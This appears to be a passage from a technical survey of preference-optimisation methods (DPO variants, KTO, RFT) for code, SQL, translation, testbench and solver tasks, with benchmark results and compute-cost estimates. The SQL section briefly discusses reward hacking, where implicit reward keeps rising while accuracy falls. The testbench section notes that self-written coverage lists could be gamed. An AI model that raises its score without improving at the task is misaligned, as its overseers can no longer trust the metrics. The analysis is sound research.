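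The CHES filter most often removed pairs of two refusals or two non-refusals. Their counterpart in code would be pairs of two passing or two failing programs. A pass-or-fail verifier produces such pairs only when a label is wrong, as in six of the 15 pairs from the ten-program example. A CHES filter might therefore also remove some of the mislabelled pairs, although nobody seems to have tested this on programs.

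When pairs are correctly labelled, keeping only those with dissimilar programs would discard much of the most precise feedback. The pair with `range(n)` and `range(n + 1)` shows exactly what the mistake is, but when two programs use different algorithms, the model must learn which of many differences matters. The filter would also discard 85% to 95% of pairs, which is only practical when sampling takes little compute.

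### Training on the part that matters

Some methods keep similar programs and change which tokens the loss acts on. They differ in how they find the relevant part.

**Focused-DPO** (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) compares the text of correct and incorrect programs. The model writes ten programs and a set of tests for each problem, and the method ranks the programs with CodeDPO's mutual scoring. It then uses the tests that the top-ranked program passes to label the other programs correct or incorrect. For each pair of a correct and an incorrect program, it finds the longest shared beginning and ending and treats the text between them as the error-prone point. It favours pairs with a large difference in score and a lot of shared text.

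To check that these points matter, the team had Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct complete partial programs. When the model continued from the shared beginning plus the correct version of the error-prone point, 90.0% of its programs passed, compared with 3.2% when it continued from the incorrect version. The shared endings were almost as common in incorrect programs (79%) as in correct ones (85%), so their presence is only weak evidence that a program works.

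The loss then gives the differing part double weight and leaves out the ending of the rejected program. In the notation of the earlier example, the margin becomes

$$2\beta\left[\Delta(d_w \mid a) - \Delta(d_l \mid a)\right] + \beta\,\Delta(e \mid a, d_w)$$

Training no longer lowers the probability of `s += i` and `return s` after the wrong loop header. It still raises their probability after the correct one, so this term acts like SFT on the ending. The shared beginning still cancels, so nothing keeps its probability from changing.

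The table compares the method with plain DPO. All models have about 7 billion parameters.

| | HumanEval+, start | HumanEval+, DPO | HumanEval+, Focused-DPO | LiveCodeBench, start | LiveCodeBench, DPO | LiveCodeBench, Focused-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-Instruct | 84.1% | 85.4% | 87.8% | 31.2% | 31.0% | 33.9% |
| DeepSeek-Coder-Instruct | 70.1% | 71.3% | 73.2% | 18.1% | 18.4% | 19.7% |
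| Magicoder | 68.3% | 70.1% | 74.4% | 19.3% | 19.8% | 21.3% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder (base) | 78.7% | 79.9% | 82.9% | 24.1% | 24.4% | 26.4% |
| DeepSeek-Coder (base) | 39.6% | 39.6% | 42.7% | 15.5% | 16.1% | 16.9% |

Focused-DPO beat DPO in all ten comparisons, by 0.8 to 4.3 points. Each gap is small, but chance is unlikely to explain such consistent results. TDPO, which instead limits how far the policy moves from the reference model at each token, made much of the same gain. On HumanEval+, it trailed Focused-DPO by 0.6 points with three of the five models.

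A further test on Qwen2.5-Coder-Instruct examined the effect of penalising the correct tokens after the bug. Putting the rejected program's ending back into the loss lowered the HumanEval+ score from 87.8% to 86.6%, or two problems, and the MBPP+ score from 76.2% to 74.9%. Penalising those tokens therefore seems to do slight harm. A badly set weight on the differing part does more. Raising that weight from 2 to 5 cut the HumanEval+ score to 76.8%, well below the starting model's.

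Focused-DPO selects pairs of similar programs, which Razin and colleagues would treat with caution. Its results suggest that such pairs are useful when the loss acts mainly on the code that differs, but we cannot tell from pass rates alone whether the method reduced displacement. The method also relies on the two programs differing in only one place. If they differ in their second line and again in their last, it treats nearly everything in between as error-prone.

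**SkelDPO** (Yu, 2026) extracts the code that fast programs have in common. It uses 2,880 APPS problems with at least ten correct solutions each, and labels the five fastest solutions to each problem efficient and the five slowest inefficient. It then keeps the tokens that appear in all five efficient solutions and replaces the rest with placeholders, which produces an efficient skeleton. The same process turns the five slowest solutions into an inefficient skeleton.

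The model then learns two tasks, writing programs and writing skeletons, with a DPO loss for each:

$$\alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}(\text{fast program, slow program}) + (1-\alpha)\,\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}(\text{fast skeleton, slow skeleton})$$

Yu used $\alpha = 0.8$. The loss on the programs themselves is unchanged, so it affects their shared endings in the same way as DPO, and any benefit has to carry over from the skeleton task.

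With $\alpha = 1$, the method is plain DPO on whole programs, which Yu labels CodeDPO. On Mercury, a benchmark of 256 LeetCode problems that also measures speed, SkelDPO raised pass@1 above this baseline by 1.6 to 4.3 points across five models. On the smaller ENAMEL benchmark, the gains were 1.4 to 6.0 points. Giving the skeletons most of the weight removed the benefit. For the smallest model, pass@1 on Mercury was 38.3% with no skeleton loss ($\alpha = 1$), 41.4% at $\alpha = 0.8$ and 37.1% at $\alpha = 0.1$.

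These are gains in correctness, although both programs in every pair were correct and differed only in speed. Mercury's speed score rose by 1.3 to 4.8 points, but it appears to count failing programs as zero, so more passing programs would raise it even if none ran faster. Dividing the speed score by the pass rate gives a rough measure of how fast the passing programs were, and by this measure SkelDPO improved only two of the five models. The skeletons may have helped mainly as extra training on how solutions are structured.

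**Function-level feedback** finds the faulty part by running it. *Function-Level Execution Feedback for Code Preference Optimization*, from August 2026, builds its data in four steps:

1. A strong code model rewrites a known solution as several functions, and the team keeps the rewrite only if it still passes the original tests.
2. The strong model writes unit tests for each function.
3. The model in training receives the same program with the function bodies removed, and fills them in eight times.
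4. The system puts each new function into the known solution and runs that function's tests, so a bug elsewhere in the model's program can't affect the result.

The method, Step-KTOder, builds on KTO instead of DPO because KTO can use a separate label for each function. Its loss is the ordinary KTO loss for the whole program plus an average KTO loss over the functions. For function $i$, the second part uses only the change in log-probability of that function's tokens:

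$$r_i = \sum_{t \in \text{function } i} \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}$$

If a program fails because one of its four functions is wrong, the whole-program loss lowers the probability of all four, but the function-level loss raises the probability of the three correct ones again.

The labels seem to mark the functions that contain the bugs. Replacing the functions labelled wrong with correct versions repaired 74.9% of the failing programs. Replacing the same number of random functions repaired 32.9%, and replacing functions labelled correct repaired 1.2%. An AI judge was a poor substitute for running the tests. It agreed with the tests on 94.1% of the failing functions but on only 52.2% of the passing ones, so it would have penalised nearly half of the correct functions. Training on its labels gave a worse model.

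Step-KTOder's gains over plain DPO were small. On BigCodeBench Hard, a set of 148 difficult problems that involve software libraries, the three models scored 6.8%, 12.8% and 12.8% with Step-KTOder and 5.4%, 11.5% and 11.5% with DPO, a difference of two problems for each model. On LiveCodeBench the differences ranged from 0 to 1.5 points. Part of the improvement came from KTO itself, since two of the models solved one more BigCodeBench Hard problem with KTO than with DPO. But Step-KTOder's advantage over KTO on both benchmarks held up in three repeated runs.

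Some of the most useful labels contradicted the result for the whole program. In more than 1,100 training examples per model, the program passed the original tests although one of its functions failed its own tests. The original tests had probably missed a case that the function's tests covered, which would make many of these programs false positives. When the team ignored these conflicts, the 3-billion-parameter model's score on BigCodeBench Hard fell from 12.8% to 11.5%, the same as with KTO alone.

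Step-KTOder needs problems that divide naturally into functions, so its training data contain fewer of the hardest contest problems. It also works at a coarser level than Focused-DPO. It applies its extra loss only to programs with at least two testable functions, and the program with the faulty `range(n)` has only one. Step-KTOder would therefore treat this program exactly as KTO does and lower the probability of every token, including the correct ones.

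## SQL and other outputs with strict formats

A text-to-SQL model turns a question in ordinary language into a query in SQL, the standard language for querying databases. A query with an invented column name does not run, and one with a missing condition runs but returns the wrong rows. Side effects of DPO that might go unnoticed in prose are therefore easy to count in SQL.

### DPO on bare queries

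Liu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering the Impact of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning for Direct Preference Optimization*, trained ten open models with 6.7 to 15 billion parameters on Bird, a benchmark with 9,428 training questions and 1,534 evaluation questions about large databases. They began with SFT on the reference queries. Each fine-tuned model then wrote 16 queries per training question, and a query counted as correct only if it returned the same result as the reference query. They formed each preference pair by randomly picking one correct and one incorrect query for the same question. This gave 1,500 to 2,500 pairs per model, which they used for eight passes of DPO with $\beta = 0.1$.

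The table shows the share of evaluation questions that each model answered correctly when it always picked its most likely next token. The last two columns show results for a version with written reasoning.

| | Bare SQL, SFT | Bare SQL, DPO | With reasoning, SFT | With reasoning, DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-LLM 7B | 51.8% | 51.2% | 54.3% | 55.9% |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 59.0% | 59.8% | 56.8% | 61.2% |
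| Qwen2.5 7B | 58.8% | 59.0% | 57.4% | 61.9% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 64.3% | 63.5% | 63.2% | 65.3% |
| DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B | 60.6% | 60.9% | 61.5% | 63.8% |
| CodeLlama 7B | 57.0% | 55.7% | 58.2% | 61.3% |
| CodeLlama 13B | 60.0% | 60.2% | 62.0% | 63.9% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 61.6% | 61.3% | 60.8% | 63.4% |
| CodeS 7B | 56.8% | 56.6% | 56.7% | 57.5% |
| CodeS 15B | 58.3% | 58.2% | 58.6% | 61.1% |

On bare SQL, DPO lowered accuracy for six of the ten models. The changes were small, from −1.3 to +0.8 points, where one point is about 15 questions. When the models sampled their answers instead, DPO raised accuracy for all ten, by 0.3 to 1.9 points. These results suggest that DPO had almost no effect on accuracy here.

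The queries deteriorated more clearly. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the share that would not run rose from 2.0% to 19.6%, and the average query grew from 173 to 219 characters. One query stated its conditions in Chinese, although the training data contained no Chinese. Another repeated the word "alignment" over and over, and others had missing spaces or unmatched brackets. These errors would be consistent with likelihood displacement if the lost probability went to text that appears in no pair. Overall accuracy could still hold at 59.0% if most of the broken queries would have been wrong anyway, but the 19.6% may also have been measured late in training, after accuracy had dropped.

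After each pass, Liu and colleagues also sampled new queries and computed their average implicit reward, which kept rising after accuracy had peaked and begun to fall. They call this reward hacking, meaning that the model raises its score without getting better at the task, and conclude that the implicit reward model mistakenly rates the outputs as improving. A simpler reading is that the policy kept drifting away from its starting point, since the implicit reward averaged over the policy's own samples is $\beta$ times the KL divergence from the reference model. This average doesn't measure whether the queries were good.

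The usual fixes helped little. With Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, changing $\beta$ to 0.05 or 0.2 lowered accuracy to 57.6% or 57.8%, respectively. Adding an SFT term to the loss gave 60.0%, and KTO gave 59.8%. Eight passes is a lot for DPO (Miao and colleagues made one), but stopping earlier would probably not have helped much either, since even the better models improved by less than a point.

### Adding written reasoning

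Having the models write out their reasoning along with the query did work. For each training question, Liu and colleagues gave GPT-4o-mini the question, its database and the reference query, and had it write 16 step-by-step solutions. They ran SFT on these solutions and then repeated the same DPO procedure, so both responses in a pair now contained reasoning as well as a query.

DPO then improved all ten models, by 0.8 to 4.5 points. SFT with reasoning was on average no better than SFT on bare queries, so nearly all of the benefit of reasoning appeared during DPO. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct rose from 57.4% to 61.9%, and the share of its queries that would not run fell from 7.6% to 5.1%. The three values of $\beta$ now gave almost the same accuracy.

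On Spider, an easier text-to-SQL benchmark, DPO with reasoning raised the accuracy of three models by 1.4 to 3.3 points, but they ended only 0.5 to 0.7 points above SFT on bare queries. The models already solved nearly all of Spider's training questions, which left at most 300 preference pairs for DPO.

Liu and colleagues argue that reasoning gives DPO logical steps to correct and makes the implicit reward better at distinguishing correct answers from incorrect ones. Their error counts for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct partly support this. With reasoning, DPO fixed 18 of 56 queries that joined tables on the wrong column, compared with 12 of 77 without it. For queries that did not account for duplicate or missing values, it fixed 12 of 30 with reasoning and 3 of 31 without. It fixed few syntax errors either way, 2 of 15 with reasoning and 2 of 14 without.

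The evidence about the implicit reward is weaker. On the same queries, it ranked pairs of correct and incorrect queries more accurately in the model trained with reasoning than in the one trained without it. But the reasoning model was also given the text around each query, which may have explicitly described the mistake.

### Is it the reasoning?

Adding reasoning changed several things at once. The average training response grew from 44 tokens to 404. The two responses in a pair also differed more, because two explanations of the same query rarely use the same words. A stronger model had also written the examples.

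Liu and colleagues tested only the last of these, by having other models write the reasoning for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. With reasoning from a 1.5-billion-parameter model, accuracy was 40.9% after SFT and 59.1% after DPO. With reasoning from a 32-billion-parameter model, the figures were 59.3% and 62.5%. DPO can therefore improve accuracy even when the teacher is weak. But most of the 18-point gain with the smaller teacher only recovered accuracy lost by SFT on its poor reasoning, since SFT on bare queries had already reached 58.8%.

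Length could matter because the DPO loss adds up changes over all tokens. At $\beta = 0.1$, a pair keeps producing a fairly large gradient until the gap in log-probability reaches about 22. If the whole gap came from the rejected response, each token of a 44-token query would have to become 39% less likely on average, compared with 5% for a 404-token response. A long response can thus reach the same gap with much smaller changes to the model. This is an inference from the formula, and nobody seems to have tested it with, say, meaningless filler of the same length.

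*ExCoT* (Zhai, Xu and colleagues, 2025) provides some evidence on the difference between paired responses, using a much larger model, Llama-3.1 70B. GPT-4o wrote up to 32 solutions per question without seeing the reference query, and the correct ones became SFT data. Llama was then trained with one round of DPO on pairs of GPT-4o's solutions and two more rounds on pairs of its own. The table shows accuracy on Bird. In the long format, the model splits the question into smaller ones, drafts a partial query for each and combines these queries.

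| | SFT | After off-policy DPO | After on-policy DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reasoning | 62.0% | not reported | 60.0% |
| Short reasoning | 58.5% | 64.4% | 65.1% |
| Long reasoning | 58.1% | 66.3% | 68.5% |

The pattern is the same as in the smaller models. DPO without reasoning ended two points below SFT, and DPO with reasoning gained up to ten points. Reasoning alone did not help, since asking the original model to reason lowered its accuracy from 57.4% to 52.6%.

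Zhai and colleagues also compared ways of choosing pairs by edit distance. Each score is for one round of DPO with long reasoning:

| | Most similar pairs | Random pairs | Least similar pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Off-policy (GPT-4o's solutions) | 62.0% | 64.1% | 66.3% |
| On-policy (the model's own) | 67.2% | 66.4% | 67.0% |

They therefore used the least similar pairs for the off-policy round and the most similar ones afterwards. With on-policy pairs, which came from the model's own solutions, similarity made less than a point of difference, and the most similar pairs did best. Liu and colleagues also used on-policy pairs, so reasoning probably did not help them mainly by making the pairs less similar. The comparison is not conclusive, because even the most similar solutions here contained reasoning and may have differed more than two queries without reasoning do.

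The effects of reasoning and length remain hard to separate. Long reasoning beat short reasoning by 3.4 points, but it was also more detailed. During training, the model's reasoning grew from 560 to 910 tokens as its accuracy rose.

### Translating code with near-identical pairs

Code translation is a counterexample, because DPO helped there with no written reasoning and with pairs chosen for their similarity. In *Improving Code Translation with Syntax-Guided and Semantic-aware Preference Optimization*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained models to translate programs between C++, Java and Python. After SFT on 6,400 to 7,300 translated programs per language pair, each model wrote ten translations of every program. From these, the team formed pairs, each containing a translation that compiled and the most similar one that did not.

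A compiler checks only the form of a program, so a translation can compile and still do something else. To account for this, the team trained a small model to score how closely a translation matches the meaning of the source program. Its training data included subtly broken translations that another language model had written. If $h$ is the gap in log-probability change between the chosen and rejected programs, and $s_w$ and $s_l$ are their meaning scores, the loss with the paper's settings is

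$$-\log\sigma\left(2\beta h - (s_w - s_l)\right)$$

At the start of training $h$ is 0, so the pair's weight in the gradient is $\sigma(s_w - s_l)$. The weight is 0.88 if the program that compiles also scores 2 higher on meaning, and 0.12 if it scores 2 lower, so the model learns little from a translation that compiles but has lost the meaning.

Each score below is the share of translations that passed all tests, averaged over the six translation directions. Plain DPO used the same compiler-based pairs without the meaning scores.

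| | SFT | Plain DPO | DPO with meaning scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama 7B, TransCoder-Test | 79.6% | 81.1% | 82.8% |
| CodeLlama 7B, HumanEval-X | 66.6% | 68.3% | 69.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B, TransCoder-Test | 86.8% | 88.4% | 89.7% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B, HumanEval-X | 75.7% | 76.4% | 77.7% |

Plain DPO raised every average by 0.7 to 1.7 points, and adding the meaning scores raised them by about as much again. DPO can therefore improve strictly formatted output without reasoning or dissimilar pairs. Length could still explain the SQL results, since whole programs are usually longer than queries.

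Other preference losses were less reliable. IPO, which is meant to limit drift, did about as well as plain DPO on TransCoder-Test with Qwen2.5-Coder. But on HumanEval-X it lowered the score for translating C++ into Java from 84.8% to 44.5%, and for Python into Java from 70.1% to 34.1%. SimPO, a variant of DPO with no reference model, also did badly in those two directions. Translation from C++ and Python into other languages held up, so the models may have learned a pattern that breaks Java programs, but Wu and colleagues do not identify one.

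They also applied PPOCoder's reward and published settings to CodeT5, an older and smaller model. Its average on TransCoder-Test fell from 71.7% after SFT to 56.2%, while their own method reached 74.0%. This is weak evidence against PPO in general, because tuning improved PPO's results so much in the experiments by Xu and colleagues.

### Finding the faulty clause

An SQL query consists of clauses. `FROM` names the tables, `WHERE` filters the rows, and `SELECT` picks the columns. A wrong query often has one bad clause, but marking the whole query as wrong penalises every clause, much as plain DPO penalises the correct code around a bug.

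Lee, Na and colleagues (2026), in *EXPO-SQL*, score each clause separately. Their method is reinforcement learning, but it shows how much information a database can provide beyond pass or fail. The rewards depend on what happens when the query runs:

| | Clauses judged faulty | Other clauses |
|---|---|---|
| Correct result | none | +1.5 |
| Runs, but wrong result | −0.5 | +0.5 |
| Does not run | −1.5 | −0.5 |

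If a query does not run, the system starts from the error message and traces the offending table or column back through earlier clauses. If it runs but gives the wrong result, the system rebuilds the query one clause at a time, in the order a database evaluates them, and records how each clause changes the result, for example by removing rows. It then attributes the error to any clause whose change is of the same type as the difference between the final result and the correct one.

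This rule can mark the wrong clause as faulty. If a bad join loses some rows and a correct `WHERE` clause then removes others, the rule marks the `WHERE` clause as faulty because the final result lacks rows. The labels still seem accurate enough to help. With them, Qwen2.5-Coder 7B reached 71.3% accuracy on Bird, compared with 68.5% when every clause in a query received the same reward. On the hardest questions it scored 63.9%, while PPO and GRPO both scored 58.3% with rewards for whole queries. Halving or doubling the difference between the rewards for faulty and other clauses lowered accuracy by only about half a point.

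The 7B model also scored higher than Zhai and colleagues' 70B model, but the two studies used different base models and training data, so the comparison does not show that RL beats DPO on SQL. The same clause labels could in principle guide a DPO loss, as error-prone points do in Focused-DPO, but Lee and colleagues did not try this.

### Test inputs for hardware designs

Chip designers describe circuits in languages such as Verilog and check them with testbenches, programs that feed inputs (called stimuli) to a simulated circuit. Many testbenches run without error but exercise only a small part of the design. Engineers measure how much of the design a testbench exercises by its coverage, such as the share of lines or branches that the simulation reaches.

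*TB or Not TB* (Nadimi, Filom and colleagues, 2025) used coverage to rank testbenches. Claude Sonnet 3.5 wrote two testbenches for each design, and the one with the higher average of code, branch and functional coverage became the chosen response. A testbench that did not compile could only be the rejected response. This produced 182,870 pairs, all off-policy for the Qwen3 models that the team trained.

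Their loss is DPO's, except that each pair has its own $\beta$, which grows with the difference in coverage. This is meant to make the model learn most from clear differences. Suppose a pair with a large difference has $\beta = 0.1$ and a nearly tied pair has $\beta = 0.01$. At the start of training, the first pair has ten times the weight in the gradient. But a pair's weight also shrinks more slowly when $\beta$ is small. Once the gap in log-probability has reached 50 for both pairs, the nearly tied pair has more than five times the weight of the clear one. Multiplying the whole loss by the coverage difference, with $\beta$ fixed, would avoid this reversal.

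The team generated 20 testbenches per design with each model. In the best case, coverage was 77.27% higher than with the original Qwen3-8B. The trained models had lower average coverage than Claude Sonnet 3.5 and beat it only on the best of 20. This shows that they were inconsistent, but they are still useful because a verification engineer can run all 20 testbenches and keep the best.

The new loss gave higher coverage than plain DPO, while SFT alone gave only a limited improvement. The smallest model showed no clear differences between its original, SFT and DPO versions. These results come from a proprietary dataset with richer descriptions and higher coverage, and training on the public pairs worked less well.

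Functional coverage is also a doubtful measure here, because it counts how many of the situations listed in the testbench occur, and the model writes that list. A short list of easy situations could score highly. Nadimi and colleagues accept that their functional coverage results show only that the models can write valid lists, yet it makes up a third of the score used to choose the testbench.

### Programs for a logic solver

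In the last of these formats, the formal program is part of the reasoning. In *Sequent-Prover*, Ganguly, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained models to answer questions by writing constraints in SMT-LIB, a language for logic and arithmetic. The Z3 solver checks whether all the constraints can hold at once. The model reads the result, then either corrects its program or gives an answer.

Z3 checks only the program it receives, so if the model leaves out a premise, the solver may give a valid verdict on the wrong problem. The team therefore sorted a teacher model's trajectories (full records of its steps, solver calls and results) into three groups. Gold trajectories reached the right answer with a working, nontrivial program that represented the question. Silver ones reached the right answer with weak formal support, and the team rejected the rest. SFT used only the gold trajectories. DPO then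 trained the model to prefer gold trajectories to silver or rejected ones.

The team tested the models on 7,254 problems from 37 benchmarks, with four tries at each. For the 4-billion-parameter model, the results were:

| | Average of single tries | At least one of four correct | All four correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 85.6% | 97.0% | 64.1% |
| SFT | 96.0% | 99.5% | 89.2% |
| SFT, then DPO | 97.0% | 99.8% | 91.7% |

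Training made the model much more reliable, mostly through SFT. The DPO model solved 25 problems that the SFT model never solved in four tries, while the SFT model solved 8 that the DPO model did not. There was little room to solve more problems, since the starting model already solved 97% of them at least once. The model also learned the format almost entirely from SFT. The share of solver calls that ended in an error fell from 41.3% to 19.1% after SFT and was 19.0% after DPO.

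Larger models had less room to improve. For a 9-billion-parameter model, the share of problems with four correct answers rose from 85.8% to 92.3% with SFT and 93.4% with DPO. For a 27-billion-parameter model, SFT lowered the share from 97.7% to 97.1%, and DPO raised it to 98.6%.

DPO's extra reliability may come partly from longer training. On 1,000 problems from five harder benchmarks, Ganguly and colleagues replaced the DPO stage with more SFT, using the same amount of compute:

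| | Average of single tries | At least one of four correct | All four correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 58.5% | 71.5% | 40.9% |
| SFT, then more SFT | 59.1% | 70.0% | 44.0% |
| SFT, then DPO | 60.3% | 71.8% | 43.9% |

More SFT made the model as consistent as DPO did, but it reduced the share of problems solved at least once by 1.5 points, while DPO kept that share about level. Strozzi found a larger narrowing of this kind with repeated rounds of RFT.

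## Compute costs compared with PPO and GRPO

Ganguly and colleagues gave SFT and DPO the same compute, but most comparisons with RL do not equalise it, so part of RL's lead may come from using more compute. RFT and DPO usually need less memory and fewer arithmetic operations than GRPO or PPO. The saving in time and money is often smaller, because all four methods require programs to be written and tested.

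### Models in memory

Training a model takes much more memory than running it. With Adam, the usual optimiser, a model being trained needs about 16 bytes per parameter for its weights, a high-precision copy of them, their gradients and two running averages. A frozen model needs about 2 bytes per parameter. For 7 billion parameters, that is about 112 GB compared with 14 GB.

| | Trained models | Frozen models | Memory at 7B |
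|---|---|---|---|
| RFT | policy | none | 112 GB |
| DPO | policy | reference model | 126 GB |
| GRPO without a KL term | policy | copy of the policy for sampling | 126 GB |
| GRPO with a KL term | policy | sampling copy, reference model | 140 GB |
| PPO | policy, critic | sampling copy, reference model | 252 GB |

RFT and DPO sample before training starts, so sampling and training never need memory at the same time. PPO usually also keeps a frozen reward model in memory when training a chat model, but for code, tests replace the reward model.

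DPO does not need to keep its reference model in memory during training. The pairs and the reference model are both fixed, so a developer can compute the reference log-probabilities in advance, store one number per program and unload the model. This lowers memory use to 112 GB. Iterative DPO has to repeat the computation in every round. GRPO and PPO cannot do it in advance because they generate the programs during training.

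These figures leave out intermediate results and the cached text of unfinished responses, which can take more memory than the models. *Exploration-Preserving Policy Optimization* (Jin, Hamdaqa and Precup, 2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model on mathematics using GRPO with no KL term. Memory peaked at about 95 GB on each of eight GPUs, or about 760 GB in total. Responses could be up to 10,240 tokens long, which probably explains much of the difference from the table.

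The differences shrink with LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains small added matrices. The reference model is then the policy with those matrices switched off, so it takes no extra memory. Chaudhry used LoRA in the comparison on counting problems, and each RFT or GRPO run fitted on a single 80 GB GPU.

### A worked count of operations

A model with $N$ parameters performs about $2N$ operations per token in a forward pass, one multiplication and one addition for each parameter. Training takes about $6N$ per token, because the backward pass that computes the gradients takes twice as many operations as the forward pass.

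Suppose a model with 7 billion parameters writes eight programs for each of 10,000 prompts, and each program has 500 tokens. That makes 80,000 programs and 40 million tokens. Suppose also that 6,000 prompts yield one program for RFT or one pair for DPO. RFT then trains on 3 million tokens and DPO on 6 million, while GRPO and PPO train on all 40 million. Every method makes a single pass, and PPO's critic is as large as its policy. The table gives the operations in units of $10^{18}$, ignoring the tokens in the prompts:

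| | RFT | DPO | GRPO without KL | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing the programs ($2N \times 40$M) | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.56 |
| Old-policy probabilities ($2N \times 40$M) | – | – | 0.56 | 0.56 |
| Reference model ($2N \times 6$M for DPO, $2N \times 40$M for PPO) | – | 0.08 | – | 0.56 |
| Critic's predictions ($2N \times 40$M) | – | – | – | 0.56 |
| Training the policy ($6N \times 3$M, 6M or 40M) | 0.13 | 0.25 | 1.68 | 1.68 |
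| Training the critic ($6N \times 40$M) | – | – | – | 1.68 |
| **Total** | **0.7** | **0.9** | **2.8** | **5.6** |

By this count, GRPO needs about four times as many operations as RFT, and PPO about eight times as many. Nearly all of the difference comes from training on every program instead of a selected few.

The totals depend on the recipe. A GRPO trainer that makes only one update per batch can skip the pass for old-policy probabilities, which lowers its total to 2.2. A KL term adds 0.56. PPO often reuses its samples. In the experiments that introduced PF-PPO, Zhang and colleagues trained on each program three times on average, which would raise PPO's total here from 5.6 to 12.3. PF-PPO itself trained on only two of every five programs, so RL can also save compute by filtering.

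RFT and DPO can also take a lot of compute if they need many samples. *Towards Better Correctness and Efficiency in Code Generation* (2025) built its SFT and DPO data by sampling and testing 100 programs per problem. With 100 samples per prompt, generating the programs in the worked example would take 7.0 units, more than the whole PPO run.

### Why operations are a poor guide to time

To generate each token, the GPU has to read all the model's weights from memory, which is 14 GB for the 7-billion-parameter model. An H100, a widely used data-centre GPU, takes about 4 milliseconds to read them but only about 0.014 milliseconds to do the arithmetic. Generating many responses at once increases throughput because they share each read, but memory limits how many can run together.

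A model reads existing text faster than it writes new text, even though the number of operations per token is about the same. When it reads, it can process all the tokens together, which keeps the arithmetic units busy. *FC-SWE* (2026) estimates the running time of a software agent using rates of 15,500 tokens per second for reading and 145 for writing.

Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *ReDiPPO*, measured the effect on RL training for mathematics. They compared PPO with DAPO, a variant of GRPO, on two 4-billion-parameter models. One answers fairly directly and the other reasons at length. The table shows the average time for each stage:

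| | Qwen3-4B-Instruct | Qwen3-4B-Thinking |
|---|---|---|
| Writing responses | 1,032 s | 5,991 s |
| Old-policy probabilities and policy training | 419 s | 1,950 s |
| **DAPO total** | **1,451 s** | **7,941 s** |
| Critic's predictions | 77 s | 323 s |
| Critic training | 312 s | 1,365 s |
| **PPO total** | **1,840 s** | **9,629 s** |

In the worked example, writing accounts for 20% of GRPO's operations, and a critic increases the total by 80%, excluding the reference model. In the measurements on the Instruct model, writing took 71.1% of DAPO's time and 56.1% of PPO's, and the critic increased total time by only 26.8%. The increase on the Thinking model was 21.3%. These times exclude the two passes of pretraining each critic received before RL began.

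The operation count predicts training time reasonably well, since training the critic took about four times as long as running it, close to the predicted three. But it underestimates the time spent generating responses, which took roughly ten times as long per operation as the rest of DAPO's work on the Instruct model. That figure somewhat overstates the difference, because the generation time includes groups of responses that the trainer discarded for being all correct or all wrong.

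In the worked example, RFT uses 75% fewer operations than GRPO and 88% fewer than PPO. If generating samples were ten times as slow per operation as the other steps, RFT would take 27% less time than GRPO and 46% less than PPO, while DPO would take 24% and 44% less.

RFT and DPO also spend less time waiting for slow responses, an advantage that neither count includes. In a simple RL loop, every update waits for the slowest response in the batch, so one very long response can leave most of the hardware idle. With RFT and DPO, this happens only once per round, at the end of sampling. RL systems reduce the waiting by sampling and training at the same time. In *Agent Learning from Single-Feedback Deployment Experience* (2026), an RL run for a tool-using agent finished in 18.0 hours, although the times for its separate stages add up to more than 21 hours.

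### The cost of running tests

Tests run on ordinary processors (CPUs), so they don't appear in an operation count for the model. If each of the 80,000 programs in the worked example took two seconds to test on one processor core, the total would be only about 44 core-hours. RFT, DPO and GRPO would all run the same number of tests.

Software tasks are harder to test because each attempt needs its own copy of a repository with the right libraries installed. *Beyond Binary Verifiable Rewards* (2026) trained a 14-billion-parameter agent with RL on 64 A100 GPUs, an older type than the H100. Each run took six to eight days, or about 9,200 to 12,300 GPU-hours. A single training step could require 512 environments at once, eight for each of 64 tasks, on separate CPU machines. The paper calls setting them up a major systems challenge. RFT needs the same environments, but it can run them more slowly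 without leaving a training cluster idle.

Building the environments can cost far more than running them. *daVinci-Env* (2026) estimates 891,000 dollars for about 45,000 environments, or nearly 20 dollars each. GPUs account for 865,000 dollars of this and CPUs for only 7,000. Sampling trajectories and selecting tasks of suitable difficulty cost another 576,000 dollars. Developers can reuse the environments, but whoever needs them first must pay for them whether they train with RFT, DPO or RL, so dropping the RL loop saves a smaller share of their total cost.

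### When the saving disappears

RFT stays cheap only if it trains on few tokens. In Chaudhry's comparison from October 2026, which gave both methods 19,200 samples on the easy and mixed prompts, GRPO trained on each sample once, while RFT went over its correct samples several times. The hours below are for three training runs together on H100 GPUs:

| Prompts | RFT, tokens trained on | GRPO, tokens trained on | RFT, training hours | GRPO, training hours | RFT, tuning hours |
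|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 47.2M | 12.4M | 21.3 | 15.5 | 30.1 |
| Mixed | 15.9M | 23.0M | 7.0 | 27.1 | 22.1 |
| Curated | 13.4M | 20.6M | 5.9 | 25.1 | 18.5 |

On the easy prompts, RFT kept 13,834 correct samples and trained on them for eight passes, processing almost four times as many tokens in training as GRPO. It also took longer, even though its hours exclude sampling and GRPO's include it. The extra passes brought little benefit. The model trained for eight passes solved 67 of 100 validation problems, compared with 64 for the best setting with four passes.

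On the mixed prompts, RFT kept fewer samples and made four passes, so training took about a quarter as long as GRPO. But these hours cover only the best of the nine settings that Chaudhry tried for each RFT version. With all nine included, RFT took 51.4 hours on the easy prompts, 29.1 on the mixed ones and 24.4 on the curated ones. Only the last figure is below GRPO's, and only by 0.7 hours. GRPO's hours include no tuning, so a developer who also had to tune GRPO would save more time with RFT.

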